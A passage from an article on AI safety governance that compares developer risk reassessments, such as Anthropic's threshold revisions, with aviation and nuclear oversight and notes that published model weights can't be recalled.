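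| Regular reassessment against current criteria | Present at Anthropic, every three to six months |
| An outside authority that sets the required level of safety | Mostly missing; developers propose the level, and the EU can challenge it |
| Independent access to the evidence | Partial; the EU can demand it, while Britain relies on cooperation |
| Power to order changes to systems in use | Present in the EU; the Commons committee lists it as a gap in Britain |

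Anthropic's record of its criteria is clearer about versions than the 737 MAX's public data sheet was, and its risk report includes a section on thresholds that have changed since the previous report. But a nuclear operator can't lower the standard for its own periodic review, whereas a developer can revise a threshold shortly before assessing a model against it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic decided that its next security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, and brought that standard into force the same month. It argued that the relevant danger came from many people misusing a model, not a few employees stealing it. This may well be correct, but outsiders would have more reason to believe it if someone other than the developer had approved the change.

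Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft and nuclear regulators can shut down a reactor, but some AI models can't be withdrawn. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer. If people later decide that the model is too dangerous, the developer can stop distributing it but can't recall the copies, so a claim that the developer will withdraw the model when expectations change would be false from the day of release. The Commons committee lists safeguards for this kind of irreversible release as another gap.
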